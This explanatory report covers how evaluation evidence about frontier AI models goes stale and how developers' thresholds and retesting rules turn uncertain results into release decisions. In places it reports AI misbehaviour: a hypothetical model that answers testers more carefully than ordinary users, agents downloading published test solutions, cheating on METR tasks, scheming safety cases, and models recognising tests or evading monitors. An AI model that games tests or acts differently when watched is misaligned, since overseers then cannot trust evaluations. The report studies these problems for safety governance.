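Suppose CodeBot passes its tests. It refuses to write malware, gives only limited help with known vulnerabilities and writes secure code by default. Over the next six months, security researchers discuss vulnerabilities with it for legitimate reasons, and it becomes better at exploiting them, so the old capability result understates what it can do. Other users, most of whom have good reasons for their requests, object when it refuses. CodeBot learns that complying usually satisfies people, so it now refuses less often than the old safeguard result indicates.

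CodeBot might also learn to recognise the formal, systematic questions that testers ask, and answer those more carefully than it answers ordinary users. Then even a new test would overstate how carefully it answers ordinary users. Testing more often would not solve the problem and could make it worse, since the model would also learn from the tests.

The Initiative suggests several responses. Regulators could limit how far a model may drift from the version that passed, with an automatic retest beyond that point. Developers could log what the model learns, or keep the parts that produce safe behaviour separate from the parts that learn. Researchers might also check after every update whether the internal mechanisms behind refusals are still intact. This would be quicker than trying thousands of prompts, but they do not yet have the tools to do it.

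The Initiative itself thinks large-scale continual learning is still some way off for the leading models. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) gives this view some support. It reported in July that a new benchmark using a complex board game suggested AI struggles to learn from experience. For now, evidence about the leading models goes out of date mainly for other reasons.

### Worn-out tests, broken safeguards and a changing world

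A test becomes less useful when models get too good for it or when its questions leak. If a new model has seen the answers in training, its score partly measures memory. That makes the model look more dangerous than it is on a test of dangerous abilities, but safer than it is on a test of whether it refuses harmful requests. Scores from before the leak are unaffected, but the developer can no longer update them by running the same test on a new version.

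Models can also find the answers during the test. In early runs, Liu and Han gave agents access to the web, and those using DeepSeek and Qwen models downloaded the published solution in 71 percent of attempts. Liu and Han discarded those runs and cut off the agents' internet access.

MLCommons, a nonprofit that runs AI benchmarks, cites an independent assessment of how well 26 benchmarks resist this kind of decline. The median score was 5 out of 100. MLCommons' own safety benchmark, AILuminate, scored 75, partly because it has private questions and a reserve of replacements. MLCommons has an interest in that comparison, but it also expects AILuminate to degrade. It plans to replace questions, whatever their age, when measurements show that they no longer distinguish well between systems.

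Safeguard results tend to go out of date suddenly. A model may withstand every known attack for months until somebody finds a new one that works, and from then on the old result overstates how well the safeguards hold. How much this matters depends on how widely the attack works and how many people learn it. A developer that hosts the model can fix the weakness, and the record of the successful attack then makes the safeguards look weaker than they are.

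The outside world can change how dangerous a model is even if the model, its tools and its safeguards stay the same. Epoch AI reported a spike in disclosed software vulnerabilities after Claude Mythos arrived, and signs that AI was finding them in large numbers. Once a system's owners have patched a disclosed flaw, a model that can exploit it is less dangerous to them, and its old test result overstates the danger. Until they patch it, attackers can learn from the disclosure where to look, so the old result may understate the danger.

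Users also become more skilled. The novices in the 2025 laboratory trial had little training in using AI, and people who have since used it every day might get more help from the same models. But if attackers can already get equal help from a rival model, releasing a second one adds less danger than the developer originally estimated.

### A safety case for the near future

In May 2025 Google DeepMind published a safety case about scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals that the developer did not intend. The company argued that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro was almost certainly incapable of causing severe harm in this way. To do so, a model would need the stealth of the most skilled humans and basic situational awareness, meaning an understanding of its own circumstances. Google DeepMind concluded from its tests that the model lacked the necessary abilities, and expected this to remain true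 for "immediate successors" within four months.

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) examines the argument from outside the company. The authors came from Arcadia Impact's AI Governance Taskforce, City St George's, University of London, and the nonprofit SaferAI. Six reviewers each spent about a day a week on the review for three months. Google DeepMind clarified its main claim before they started and could comment on a draft, but the reviewers otherwise relied on published documents.

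The reviewers used Assurance 2.0, a method for checking how claims, arguments and evidence fit together and for finding "defeaters", doubts that could overturn a step. Each reviewer first read the safety case alone, so that the group would not settle on one opinion too early. The team then modelled the system, traced ways it could cause harm and wrote arguments against the safety case.

The reviewers found the scope of Google DeepMind's safety case unclear. Its main claim was that the model could not cause severe harm even if it was misaligned, but the text mostly discussed harm through scheming. The paper did not define severe harm, so the reviewers had to supply their own definition. The safety case applied to "internal deployment", but they could not tell whether this meant Google DeepMind or all of Google, which has about 185,000 employees. They also could not tell whether the claim covered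 the model alone or also its tools, memory and other software. This made it hard to judge when the safety case would expire, because nobody can tell whether a system has changed without knowing what it includes.

The reviewers judged that the tests moderately supported the claim that the model did badly on those tasks, but only weakly supported the claim that it lacked the abilities in real use. They also objected that Google DeepMind had not tied the four-month period to anything measurable. Planning, creativity and awareness of circumstances make a model more useful, so the company was working to improve some of the abilities whose absence made the model safe. The faster that work went, the sooner the conclusion would go out of date.

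Four months is a short time, since the review itself took three months and the paper appeared in April 2026, almost a year after the safety case.

Barrett and colleagues judged the safety case by the standards for a real deployment decision, although they could not establish whether Google DeepMind had used it for one or had meant it as research. They deliberately looked for reasons to think the system unsafe, and some of the documents they found missing may exist inside the company. They praised Google DeepMind for publishing the argument and attributed its gaps to the state of the whole field. But the objection about the time limit applies even to a research paper, because readers need to know when to stop relying on it.

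Barrett and colleagues recommend that developers maintain an AI safety case for as long as the system operates, as engineers do in aviation, rail and nuclear power. The developer would list the events that require a new assessment, such as a model update, a jump in capability, wider use or new information about threats. It would also state which model version and setting the safety case covers, and the level of capability beyond which the argument no longer holds. While the system is in use, the developer would collect reports of odd behaviour and near misses and revise its estimate of the risk.

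These reports matter because human oversight can weaken without anyone deciding to weaken it. The reviewers describe how a team might first let a model check minor code, then give it more important work as it does well, and supervise it less each time. After a year of this, a safety case that relies on careful human review may be too optimistic, even if the model hasn't changed.

### Measuring staleness by more than age

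Rules about retesting often use the age of the evidence because age is easy to record and hard to dispute. But age accurately measures how out of date the evidence is only if the relevant conditions change at a steady rate.

In the invented example from the previous section, the company's upper bound was 88.2 with good data or 96.5 with sparse data, against a limit of 100. If better tools raise the model's true ability by one point a month and the standard error stays the same, the upper bound reaches the limit after almost 12 months with good data and after three and a half months with sparse data. If instead a single new tool adds six points in one day, the bound from sparse data rises to 102.5 and that evidence is immediately out of date, while the bound from good data rises to 94.2, still below the limit.

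Counting changes does not work well either as a way to judge whether evidence is out of date. In *Don't Blame the Large Language Model*, Ben Sghaier, Li and colleagues (2026) found that five popular harnesses averaged between 1.5 and 18 releases a week. When they ran the same model in 35 successive releases of one harness, performance on 50 programming tasks did not improve significantly, although later releases used nearly twice as many tokens. If every release invalidated the old evidence, developers would have to retest constantly and would usually learn nothing new.

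Testers would learn more by rerunning a fixed set of tasks after a change and comparing the difference in scores with the difference between two identical runs. This check needs many tasks. Liu and Han calculate that testers would detect a difference of a dozen points only about half the time with 45 tasks, but would detect a difference of about 5 points four times out of five with 445 tasks. A check with few tasks can therefore catch a large jump in ability but may miss a series of small ones.

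Developers can also record the conditions behind each result and check which still hold. For the computing budget, they could compare what the test cost with what the same number of tokens costs now. They could also note whether the model's score was still rising when the budget ran out, which AISI has begun to check. A score that had levelled off should stay accurate for longer, because cheaper tokens alone would not raise it much. For the safeguards, they could list the attacks they tried and add new ones as people report them.

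A time limit is still useful as a backstop, because a developer cannot see tools attackers build in private or weaknesses nobody has reported.

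## How do thresholds turn uncertain results into release decisions?

Most large developers connect test results to decisions through if-then commitments: if a model has capability X, safeguards Y must be in place before release. A Carnegie Endowment primer, whose author helped develop the idea in 2023, gives an example. The dangerous capability, or "tripwire", is the ability to advise a malicious person so well that they would have a substantial chance of producing and releasing a weapon of mass destruction. A developer may offer a model with this capability only in ways that reliably stop even a determined person from getting such advice, and must store the weights where terrorists are highly unlikely to obtain them. A developer that cannot do both should neither deploy nor store the model until it can.

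People who disagree about how soon AI will become dangerous can still agree on a capability threshold, because it requires extra safeguards only for models that have the capability. METR's review *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted twelve companies with published safety policies. Every policy covered in the review's first edition, from August 2024, used capability thresholds.

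Under an if-then rule, a model either has the capability or does not, but an evaluation gives a range of possible answers. If a developer compares only its best estimate with the threshold, a model exactly at the threshold would pass about half the time, depending on which tasks were in the test. If the developer instead treats every model as safe until a test proves it dangerous, weaker tests make release easier.

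A developer can allow for uncertain results by setting a target threshold below the limit threshold, which the model must not pass. The developer aims to keep the model at the target so that errors do not carry it past the limit. The distance between the two thresholds is the safety margin.

### The invented example with two thresholds

In the invented example, the company's 95 percent upper bound was 88.2 with good data and 96.5 with sparse data. Suppose the company now sets a target of 90, below its limit of 100, and compares the upper bound with both. If the bound is below 90, the company releases the model to everyone. If the bound is between 90 and 100, it releases the model only to customers it has vetted. If the bound is above 100, it does not release the model until it has better safeguards, which would raise the limit, or better evidence.

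The company can therefore make a full release if it has good data but only a restricted one if its data are sparse, even though the estimate is 80 in both cases. To qualify for a full release with the estimate still at 80, it would need about 2.7 times as many independent trials as it had with sparse data.

The result also depends on the confidence level:

| Confidence level (invented example) | Upper bound, good data | Release | Upper bound, sparse data | Release |
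|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 84.2 | full | 88.4 | full |
| 90% | 86.4 | full | 92.8 | restricted |
| 95% | 88.2 | full | 96.5 | restricted |
| 99% | 91.6 | restricted | 103.3 | none |

If the company requires 80 percent confidence, it releases the model fully with either the sparse or the good data, but if it requires 99 percent, even the good data are not enough for a full release. The company cannot use statistics to choose the confidence level, because that choice sets how often it is willing to be wrong, which should depend on how much damage a mistake would do.

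At 95 percent confidence, a model whose true ability is exactly 100 would get an upper bound below 100 in one out of twenty evaluations. The target makes a full release of such a model much less likely. With sparse data, its bound would fall below 90 only about 0.4 percent of the time. As a result, the company also often restricts safe models. A model with a true ability of 80 would qualify for full release in about 64 percent of evaluations with good data, but in only 26 percent with sparse data.

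These percentages hold only if the company fixes the rule and the number of evaluations in advance. If it could repeat a sparse evaluation five times and keep the most favourable result, a model at the limit would get at least one bound below 100 about 23 percent of the time.

The margin also covers errors that the standard error leaves out. In the earlier example, the poor harness would have led the company to give a full release to a model that should have had a restricted one, but the correct bound with good data, 93.2, would still have been below the limit.

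### How three companies set their lines

OpenAI's April 2025 framework defines its High and Critical levels mostly in words. In cybersecurity, a High model can, for example, automate whole operations against "reasonably hardened" targets. A Critical model can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in "many" hardened critical systems without human help. In biology, a High model gives novices meaningfully more help in making a known threat than the tools available in 2021 did. Fixing the baseline in 2021 keeps the threshold from rising as AI help becomes common.

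OpenAI first runs automated tests with "indicative thresholds", scores set in advance to signal that a model may have reached a capability level. The company's advisory group then considers all the evidence and decides whether the model has crossed the threshold, or asks for a deeper investigation such as a laboratory study. Under the framework, any single elicitation result counts as a lower bound on what the model can do. OpenAI promises to account for this uncertainty but sets no specific margin for it. The High threshold is not a target threshold for Critical either, because it marks a different danger and carries its own obligations.

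Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) comes closer to using two levels of threshold. The main ones, Critical Capability Levels, are each defined as the minimum abilities a model would need to cause severe harm along a particular path. Below them, Google sets "alert thresholds", which should warn it that a model may reach the critical level before the next full assessment. The gap, which Google calls a safety buffer, allows for progress between tests as well as error in them. Google can test more often or adjust the alert thresholds if progress speeds up.

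When a model reaches an alert threshold, Google assesses how close it is to the critical level and writes a response plan. The plan usually includes safeguards, but restrictions are not automatic. If Google finds that the model is still far from the critical level and the risk is acceptable, the plan may include changing the alert threshold. That is reasonable when the original test was too easy, but a company under pressure to release could also change a threshold because it is inconvenient. Google does not specify the buffer's size and acknowledges that its assessments will often involve some subjective analysis.

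In its first policy, from 2023, Anthropic called for a sixfold buffer in effective compute, which is training computation adjusted for better algorithms. Its tests were supposed to give a warning when a dangerous model would still take about six times as much effective compute to train. To design such a test, Anthropic would have to know which score on a current model predicts a dangerous ability after a sixfold increase. According to its log of policy changes (Anthropic, 2026), the company admitted in October 2024 that its evaluations in one domain had not been explicitly designed to establish the buffer. It could not confidently predict the buffer with its techniques, so it had relied on observation and rough predictions.

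Anthropic judged that the lack of quantitative predictions posed minimal risk because capabilities were improving fairly smoothly with scale, but expected that it might need such predictions later. This matters in other domains too, because a margin of "six times" looks precise even when nobody can measure it.

A numerical threshold can also be ambiguous. In February 2026, Anthropic described one threshold for AI research as compressing two years of progress at the 2018–2024 rate into one. This could mean either twice the progress in AI capabilities or twice the productivity of researchers, and in April Anthropic clarified that it meant the former. OpenAI's Critical level for self-improvement similarly includes producing a new generation of model in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, and sustaining that pace for several months. OpenAI's indicative scores and Anthropic's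 old buffer are also numerical. The definitions of dangerous help with weapons or hacking depend on judgement, as does the final decision at OpenAI and Google, even when a number prompts it.

### Four models that developers could not clear

When the evidence doesn't settle whether a model has crossed a threshold, a developer can treat it as having crossed, as a precaution. Anthropic did this in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 with the safeguards it had planned for models that could substantially help someone make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. In one small trial, people drafting plans to acquire biological weapons scored about two and a half times as high with the model as with the internet alone. Anthropic had not concluded that Opus 4 had passed the threshold, but it could no longer clearly rule this out, as it had for its earlier models. It added classifiers that blocked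 a narrow range of dangerous requests and tightened security around the weights.

OpenAI did much the same in July 2025 with ChatGPT agent, a system that browses the web and carries out tasks on a computer. OpenAI defines High capability in biology as being able to meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. It had no definitive evidence that ChatGPT agent could do this, but it applied the High safeguards, which included training the model to refuse, monitoring conversations and acting against suspicious accounts.

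In February 2026 OpenAI extended the approach to cybersecurity with the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. The company again lacked definitive evidence that the model could automate a cyberattack from beginning to end, but it still treated the model as High. It released the model with automated monitoring and a programme that gave vetted security workers easier access.

In all three cases, the developer released the model with extra protection. The fourth classification had a more serious consequence because it concerned the Critical level. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, a model still in development. It based this on expert assessments and several days of internal evaluations, which showed large advances in coding and hacking. In June, OpenAI had judged GPT-5.6 Sol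 to be below the same threshold.

OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements. It isolated test environments, restricted the model's access to networks and tools, and added monitors that read the model's written reasoning and could trigger a halt to dangerous activity. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* reports that the company also told the White House it planned to delay the release.

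The 2025 framework calls for a complete halt to development once a model is Critical, until OpenAI has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard. OpenAI's response to an unresolved result was narrower and allowed work that met the new requirements to continue. Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported "preliminary evidence" that Astra might meet the threshold. This is a stronger claim than being unable to rule it out, which would also be true of a developer that had run no tests.

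### When "cannot rule out" fits every model

As models improve and tests become too easy, developers will be able to rule out less and less. Eventually the precautionary label may apply to every new model and no longer distinguish between them. This has already happened to some extent in biology, where GPT-5.6 Sol has the same High classification that ChatGPT agent had almost a year earlier. In the invented example with sparse data, any estimate above about 83.6 gives an upper bound above 100, so a model measured at 84 would get the same label as one measured at 99.

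In February 2026, Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the company's threshold for automating AI research, but added that ruling this out with confidence was becoming harder and required more subjective assessments than it would like. Anthropic had already committed to publishing a sabotage risk report for every new frontier model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5, so the requirement to publish a report doesn't depend on an uncertain judgment about whether a model has crossed the threshold.

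Finer levels would also preserve some information. OpenAI's framework also had Low and Medium levels until 2025, when the company dropped them because they played no part in its operations. The review *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* objects that these levels had provided a scale for comparing how dangerous models were, even if they triggered no safeguards. A developer could meet this objection more directly by publishing its estimate and upper bound alongside the label.

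Defenders of precautionary classification can reply that it is meant to assign the burden of proof. A developer that wants to release a model knows the most about it and can pay for more tests, so it is reasonable to ask the developer to show that a danger is absent. A rule that allowed release unless someone proved a danger would reward companies for testing badly. In the invented example, the company with sparse data has a reason to collect more, because better evidence could allow a full release.

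This incentive disappears if no affordable test could clear the model. The company would do better to spend its money on safeguards, and the classification would become a permanent requirement for all strong models. That may be acceptable where a mistaken classification does little harm. If Opus 4 was below the threshold, some users lost answers on a few subjects, whereas if Astra was below it, OpenAI slowed a major project unnecessarily. The developer should bear the burden of proof in both cases, but it has far more reason to pay for decisive evidence when the classification leads to a pause than when it leads to a filter.

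### Detecting that a model has crossed the line

Better analysis can sometimes replace expensive tests. *On Forecasting Lags in AI Risk Evaluation* (Bova, 2025) simulated how long testers with a limited budget would take to notice that models had crossed a threshold. Like METR, it measured tasks by how long they take humans, and it set the threshold at about two weeks of work. Based on METR's data, it assumed that the length of tasks models can complete doubles about every seven months. The simulation tested a new model every three months from 2025 to 2030.

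A complete evaluation in the simulation covers tasks ranging from those the model solves 90 percent of the time to those it solves 10 percent of the time. The cost of running a task roughly doubles when its length doubles, so the longest tasks take most of the money. If the difficulty range is wide, tasks at least half as long as the longest one account for about half the total cost. Simulated testers who run short of money drop the hardest tasks first.

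Bova compared two ways of turning the remaining results into a warning. One adds up the model's success rates, giving more weight to harder tasks, and issues a warning when the total reaches a fixed score. This worked well only with close to the full budget. With less money, the warning came late or, increasingly often, never came. Tasks the model isn't given add nothing to its total, so the total stays low however capable the model becomes.

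The other method fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped line showing how the success rate falls as tasks get longer, and uses it to estimate the task length at which the model would succeed half the time. Because the curve can extend beyond the task lengths tested, this method triggered the alarm at the right time even after large budget cuts.

The simulation gives the second method an advantage because Bova generated the models' results from the same kind of curve that the method fits, and real models may not follow that curve as closely. METR could not get a robust estimate when it used this approach on GPT-5.6 Sol, because of cheating and a shortage of long tasks. The argument against the first method is stronger because that argument depends only on the missing tasks. If a developer sets a pass mark and later drops its hardest tasks to save money, the threshold becomes harder to reach even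 though the pass mark is the same.

### A limit based on predicting text

*People must remain in control of the future*, published by OpenAI leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman on 30 November 2026, suggested setting thresholds with a quite different measure, perplexity. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next token in text it has not seen, and a lower figure means better predictions. The thresholds would limit how far AI may exceed human ability. They would change over time, and developers would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one.

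Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had made the technical case in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. Developers usually work with the logarithm of perplexity, called the loss. On OpenAI's main test data, its own computer code, GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. If these are natural logarithms, as is usual, GPT-3.5 gave the correct next token a typical probability of 37 percent. A later model began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics at a loss of about 0.76, where that probability is 47 percent. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities between 0.70 and 0.68, but does not know what they will be.

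Pachocki proposes that developers agree not to go below a certain loss until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough to meet a concrete milestone. One possible milestone is a successor to today's monitors, which read a model's written reasoning. The condition in this if-then commitment is much easier to measure than a dangerous ability, because every token in the test text counts as a trial and the result does not depend on whether testers built a good harness. But Pachocki accepts that even a precise measurement of loss is only indirect evidence about danger, because loss measures prediction. He also concedes that companies use different data, that nobody knows the lowest possible loss, and that the measure misses advances made after the first stage of training.

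The first stage of training, pretraining, teaches a model to predict text. In the second, reinforcement learning, the model practises tasks and receives rewards for doing them well. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, welcomed OpenAI's data and published Anthropic's own loss curve, but argued that loss has three drawbacks as the basis for a limit.

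His first objection is that loss does not register progress from reinforcement learning. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, reports the figures he used, which compare OpenAI's losses with scores on Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index:

| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
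| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model. The blogger thezvi noticed the same problem over a longer period in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, pointing out that OpenAI's graph shows little difference in pretraining between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later. Kaplan concludes that loss tends to give a lower bound on a model's capabilities, but not an upper one. Developers can therefore treat a low loss as a sign that a model is strong, but they cannot conclude from a high loss that it is weak enough to release.

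Kaplan also expects developers to game the measure. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), he argues that a company could, at almost no cost, change its training so that the loss looks worse while the model stays just as capable. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, give the extreme example of a model that never produces the letter Z. It would have infinite perplexity on ordinary text but could still be extremely capable. Auditors would easily notice this trick but might miss subtler ones, and it may be unclear whether an unusual training method is cheating.

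The remaining objection is that if a limit covers only pretraining, companies will put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to produce models that act against their developers' intentions. Anthropic has thousands of training environments for this stage, and 凤凰网 reports that the company has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* adds that Anthropic's automated misalignment scores were lower for models with more pretraining, at 3.19 for Haiku 5.5 and 2.67 for Fable 5.2. Kaplan cautions that the larger models are also better at recognising tests, which makes their scores harder to interpret.

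The two companies disagree less than this exchange might suggest, since Pachocki proposed limits based on "perplexity and other measurements". Kaplan would add a capability score measured after all training, direct tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and a measure of how much AI is speeding up AI research. These additions would catch a model like o3, but they would also bring back the problems perplexity was meant to avoid, sparse data and weak elicitation.

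Larsen and colleagues favour adopting even the simple limit, because it would slow development and companies could improve the standard later. They are more worried that companies could keep discovering better training methods without using them, then advance very quickly once somebody relaxed or broke the limit. Larsen and colleagues would therefore restrict that research as well, and they want a neutral third party to judge compliance, which Pachocki's post does not provide for.

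## What do current rules say about the age of evaluation evidence?

AI developers' own policies and recent rules in the European Union and California set reassessment triggers, which are conditions under which a developer must test or report on a model again. A trigger can be the passage of time, a rise in effective compute, or an event such as an update, a new tool or an incident. None of the rules in this section automatically reduces a model's deployment when the evidence about it gets old.

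### Time, effective compute and events

A time limit catches slow, unannounced changes, such as falling token prices and better public tools. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) used calendar time to account for improvements in fine-tuning and elicitation because the company could not measure their effect more precisely. But a time limit misses sudden changes between tests, and more change builds up between tests when progress speeds up.

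A compute trigger adjusts to the speed of progress. Under Anthropic's 2025 policy, effective compute has risen fourfold when a new pretrained model does as well on relevant tasks as the older model would have with four times the training compute. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives a ninefold rise in a year as an example of normal progress, with three times as much computing power and algorithms three times as efficient. At that rate, effective compute doubles in just under four months and quadruples in about seven and a half.

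If progress became twice as fast, effective compute would rise 81-fold in a year and quadruple in less than four months. A developer that must test after each fourfold rise would then have to test twice as often. With a six-month limit between tests instead, a developer would test no more often, although effective compute would rise ninefold between tests rather than threefold.

Compute triggers can miss improvements made after pretraining. A trigger based only on pretraining would have missed the improvement from GPT-4o to OpenAI's o1, which was much more capable with about the same pretraining loss. Effective compute also doesn't change when attackers build a better harness for a model already in use.

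Event triggers catch abrupt changes if the developer notices the changes and judges them important. Some of these triggers are circular. OpenAI's 2025 framework covers small updates with "unexpectedly significant increases in capability", but OpenAI can recognise such an increase only by testing for it. Developers can partly solve this by running cheap automated tests on every version and saving expensive tests for versions whose scores jump.

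In the invented example with sparse data, tools that add one point a month raise the upper bound to the limit after three and a half months. Testing every three months would produce a new result before then, but testing every six months would leave the bound above the limit for two and a half months. A compute trigger would never require a test, because the model itself has not changed. If a single new tool added six points in one day, only an event trigger would lead to a prompt test, and only if the company knew about the tool.

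### How Anthropic's three months became six

Anthropic's first policy, from September 2023, called for evaluations every three months. In October 2024 Anthropic disclosed that it had finished its latest round three days late. It said the delay gave its teams time to improve elicitation, which made the evaluations better. It also admitted that some evaluations had lacked basic techniques, such as prompting the model to reason step by step or taking the best of several answers. In the disclosure, Anthropic judged that these lapses posed minimal risk and did not mention restricting any model while the evaluations were overdue.

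The company then extended the interval to six months. It said the three-month schedule had forced teams to prioritize frequent evaluations over more comprehensive testing and better methods. This is a serious argument, because rushed tests tend to understate what a model can do, and a recent rushed result may mislead more than an older, careful one. But the extension also gave tools and attack methods twice as long to improve between tests. A short grace period would have been enough if the three days had been the only problem.

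Under the new schedule, Anthropic compared each model with the last one it had tested comprehensively. It had to run another comprehensive assessment once effective compute had risen fourfold or six months of improvements in fine-tuning and elicitation had accumulated, or whenever the officer responsible for the policy ordered one. Otherwise, even a new model needed no further testing. The 2025 version set a target of about a month for finishing the tests and making a decision, so a result could be roughly seven months old before the company replaced it.

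The 2025 policy also required testers to allow for their results going out of date. They had to forecast informally how much more training and better elicitation would raise the results before the next round of testing. To pass, a model had to be unlikely to reach a danger threshold unless widely accessible enhancements advanced surprisingly fast. Anthropic included this margin partly in case someone stole the model and improved it in the months after testing, but conceded that such effects were very difficult to estimate. Anthropic also had to re-approve its stronger safeguards at least once a year.

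In February 2026, version 3 of the policy replaced this schedule with Risk Reports. Each report describes the capabilities of Anthropic's models, the safeguards in place and why the company thinks the benefits justify the remaining risk. Anthropic has committed to publishing one every three to six months, instead of with each new model.

Version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July 2026, introduced a coverage date. Each report now describes the situation on a particular day, no more than 30 days before publication. It covers every model that is public on that day, and any internal models that Anthropic has determined could pose significantly greater risks, through misalignment or automated research, than the models in earlier reports. Anthropic may add newer information but does not guarantee that it is complete. The company wanted thorough reports that would stay applicable for several months,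 and found it hard to include very recent changes at short notice.

A Risk Report's coverage date shows how old its information is, but that date can be up to a month before publication. If Anthropic published reports six months apart, each describing the situation 30 days earlier, the latest report would be about seven months out of date just before the next one appeared. The test results in it could be older still, because the policy sets no maximum age for them and updating the company's assessment does not necessarily mean rerunning the tests.

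Between reports, Anthropic must publish a separate analysis when it publicly deploys a model significantly more capable than any whose main risks it has already analysed publicly. For an internal model, it has 30 days to publish one from when it determines that the model could pose significantly greater risks than those it has analysed publicly, so the deadline depends on Anthropic's own judgement. A new attack on an old model, or a better harness for it, does not require a separate analysis.

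Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, welcome the Risk Reports because they cover internal models and explain why Anthropic decided to proceed. But Williams and Freund point out that the company largely checks itself, since it sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact. An outside review of a report is mandatory only in narrow circumstances, although the trust that helps oversee Anthropic has been able to request one since April 2026.

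### OpenAI's changing triggers

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) called for evaluations as often as necessary to catch any non-trivial change in capability, including whenever effective compute more than doubled or there was a major algorithmic breakthrough. A dedicated team had to send a monthly report to the company's leaders and board, who could change the schedule.

In one scenario in the framework, the team discovers a much more effective prompting technique, which leads it to forecast that a model in training will reach the Critical level in cybersecurity within six months. The team requests an urgent review, and OpenAI stops training the model until it has sufficient safeguards. In *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, the blogger thezvi warned that a company could meet safety requirements like these by checking boxes while defeating their purpose.

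The April 2025 revision of OpenAI's framework sets no compute multiple or fixed interval for retesting models. It applies to every frontier model OpenAI plans to release. It also applies to significant changes in how people can use an existing model, such as permission to fine-tune it, if the old reports no longer reasonably fit. OpenAI explained that it was releasing models more often and needed automated tests that could keep up, with occasional deeper studies to validate them. It promised to watch for new elicitation techniques and reassess its evaluations "as needed". The only deadline is for the framework itself, which OpenAI must review at least once a year.

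A six-month interval appeared in May 2026 in the Frontier Governance Framework, which OpenAI (2026) published to explain how its practices align with new legal requirements. OpenAI now decides every six months whether to update the Model Report, its record of how it assessed and reduced a model's risks, for each of its most capable models. According to OpenAI, no update is necessary in three cases:

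- The model's capabilities have not materially changed since the last update.
- OpenAI plans to release a more capable model in less than a month.
- The model counts as similarly safe or safer under the EU's Code of Practice.

The first exception could leave an old report in place while the world around the model changes, for instance if tokens become cheaper. A separate duty partly covers such cases by requiring OpenAI to update the report whenever it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined its basis for accepting the risks. The examples given are further training, riskier uses or integrations, and a serious incident. OpenAI also records in advance the foreseeable conditions under which its justification may no longer hold. The reviewers of Google DeepMind's safety case recommended much the same. Such a list makes it easier to tell when the evidence is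 out of date.

### Other companies

*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found rules on evaluation frequency in nine of the twelve policies it compared in December 2025. The policies without them were Cohere's, NVIDIA's and xAI's. Google DeepMind tied its assessments to events. It assessed a new frontier model before the first external deployment, and later versions if they had meaningful new capabilities or performed materially better. This duty ended when Google DeepMind retired the model or deployed a more capable one. People may keep using the older model after that, while attackers' tools for it continue to improve.

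Microsoft and Naver, a South Korean internet company, specified how often they would evaluate their models. Microsoft ran a preliminary assessment at least every six months to catch progress in fine-tuning and tools, and followed it with a deeper one if a model showed frontier capabilities. Naver aimed to evaluate its systems for the risk of losing control of them every three months, or sooner if performance had increased sixfold. Naver proposed using the amount of computation as an indicator of performance, so its sixfold condition resembles the compute triggers at Anthropic and OpenAI.

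G42, a company based in Abu Dhabi, presumed that its model was below a danger threshold if it did worse on relevant public benchmarks than another organisation's model that had definitively tested below that threshold. This avoids an expensive evaluation, but the presumption becomes outdated when the other organisation's result does. For example, a better harness could have made both models more dangerous since that test.

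### The EU Code and California's SB 53

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI gives developers of the most powerful models a way to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories must complete a full risk assessment before putting a model on the market. They must also run lighter evaluations at suitable trigger points, which they can define by time, training compute, stage of development, number of users or the computing budget for each task. Once a model is on the market, they must monitor it and take serious incidents into account.

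After that, the Code requires signatories to repeat the full assessment and update their Model Report if they have reasonable grounds to believe that something, including a change outside the model, has materially undermined their justification for accepting the risks. They must also give the EU's AI Office an updated report at least every six months for their most capable models on the market.

California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to publish a report before or when they deploy a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an existing one. The report must summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk. Developers do not have to publish another deployment report if a public model has not changed substantially. For risks from internal use, they must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment every three months, or on another reasonable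 schedule that they specify. This provision does not itself require new tests every quarter.

The law may also make some voluntary promises enforceable. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) reports that SB 53 provides for fines of up to $1 million each time a developer violates its own published framework, although what counts as a violation is legally unclear. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework serves as its framework under the law. Anthropic calls its Responsible Scaling Policy voluntary and deals with SB 53 in separate documents. OpenAI could therefore be fined for breaking a promise in its framework, while Anthropic probably would not be fined for a late Risk Report.

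| Rule | Time | Growth in compute or performance | Events | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, October 2024 to February 2026 | Test after 6 months of accumulated improvements | 4 times | At the responsible officer's discretion | Company policy |
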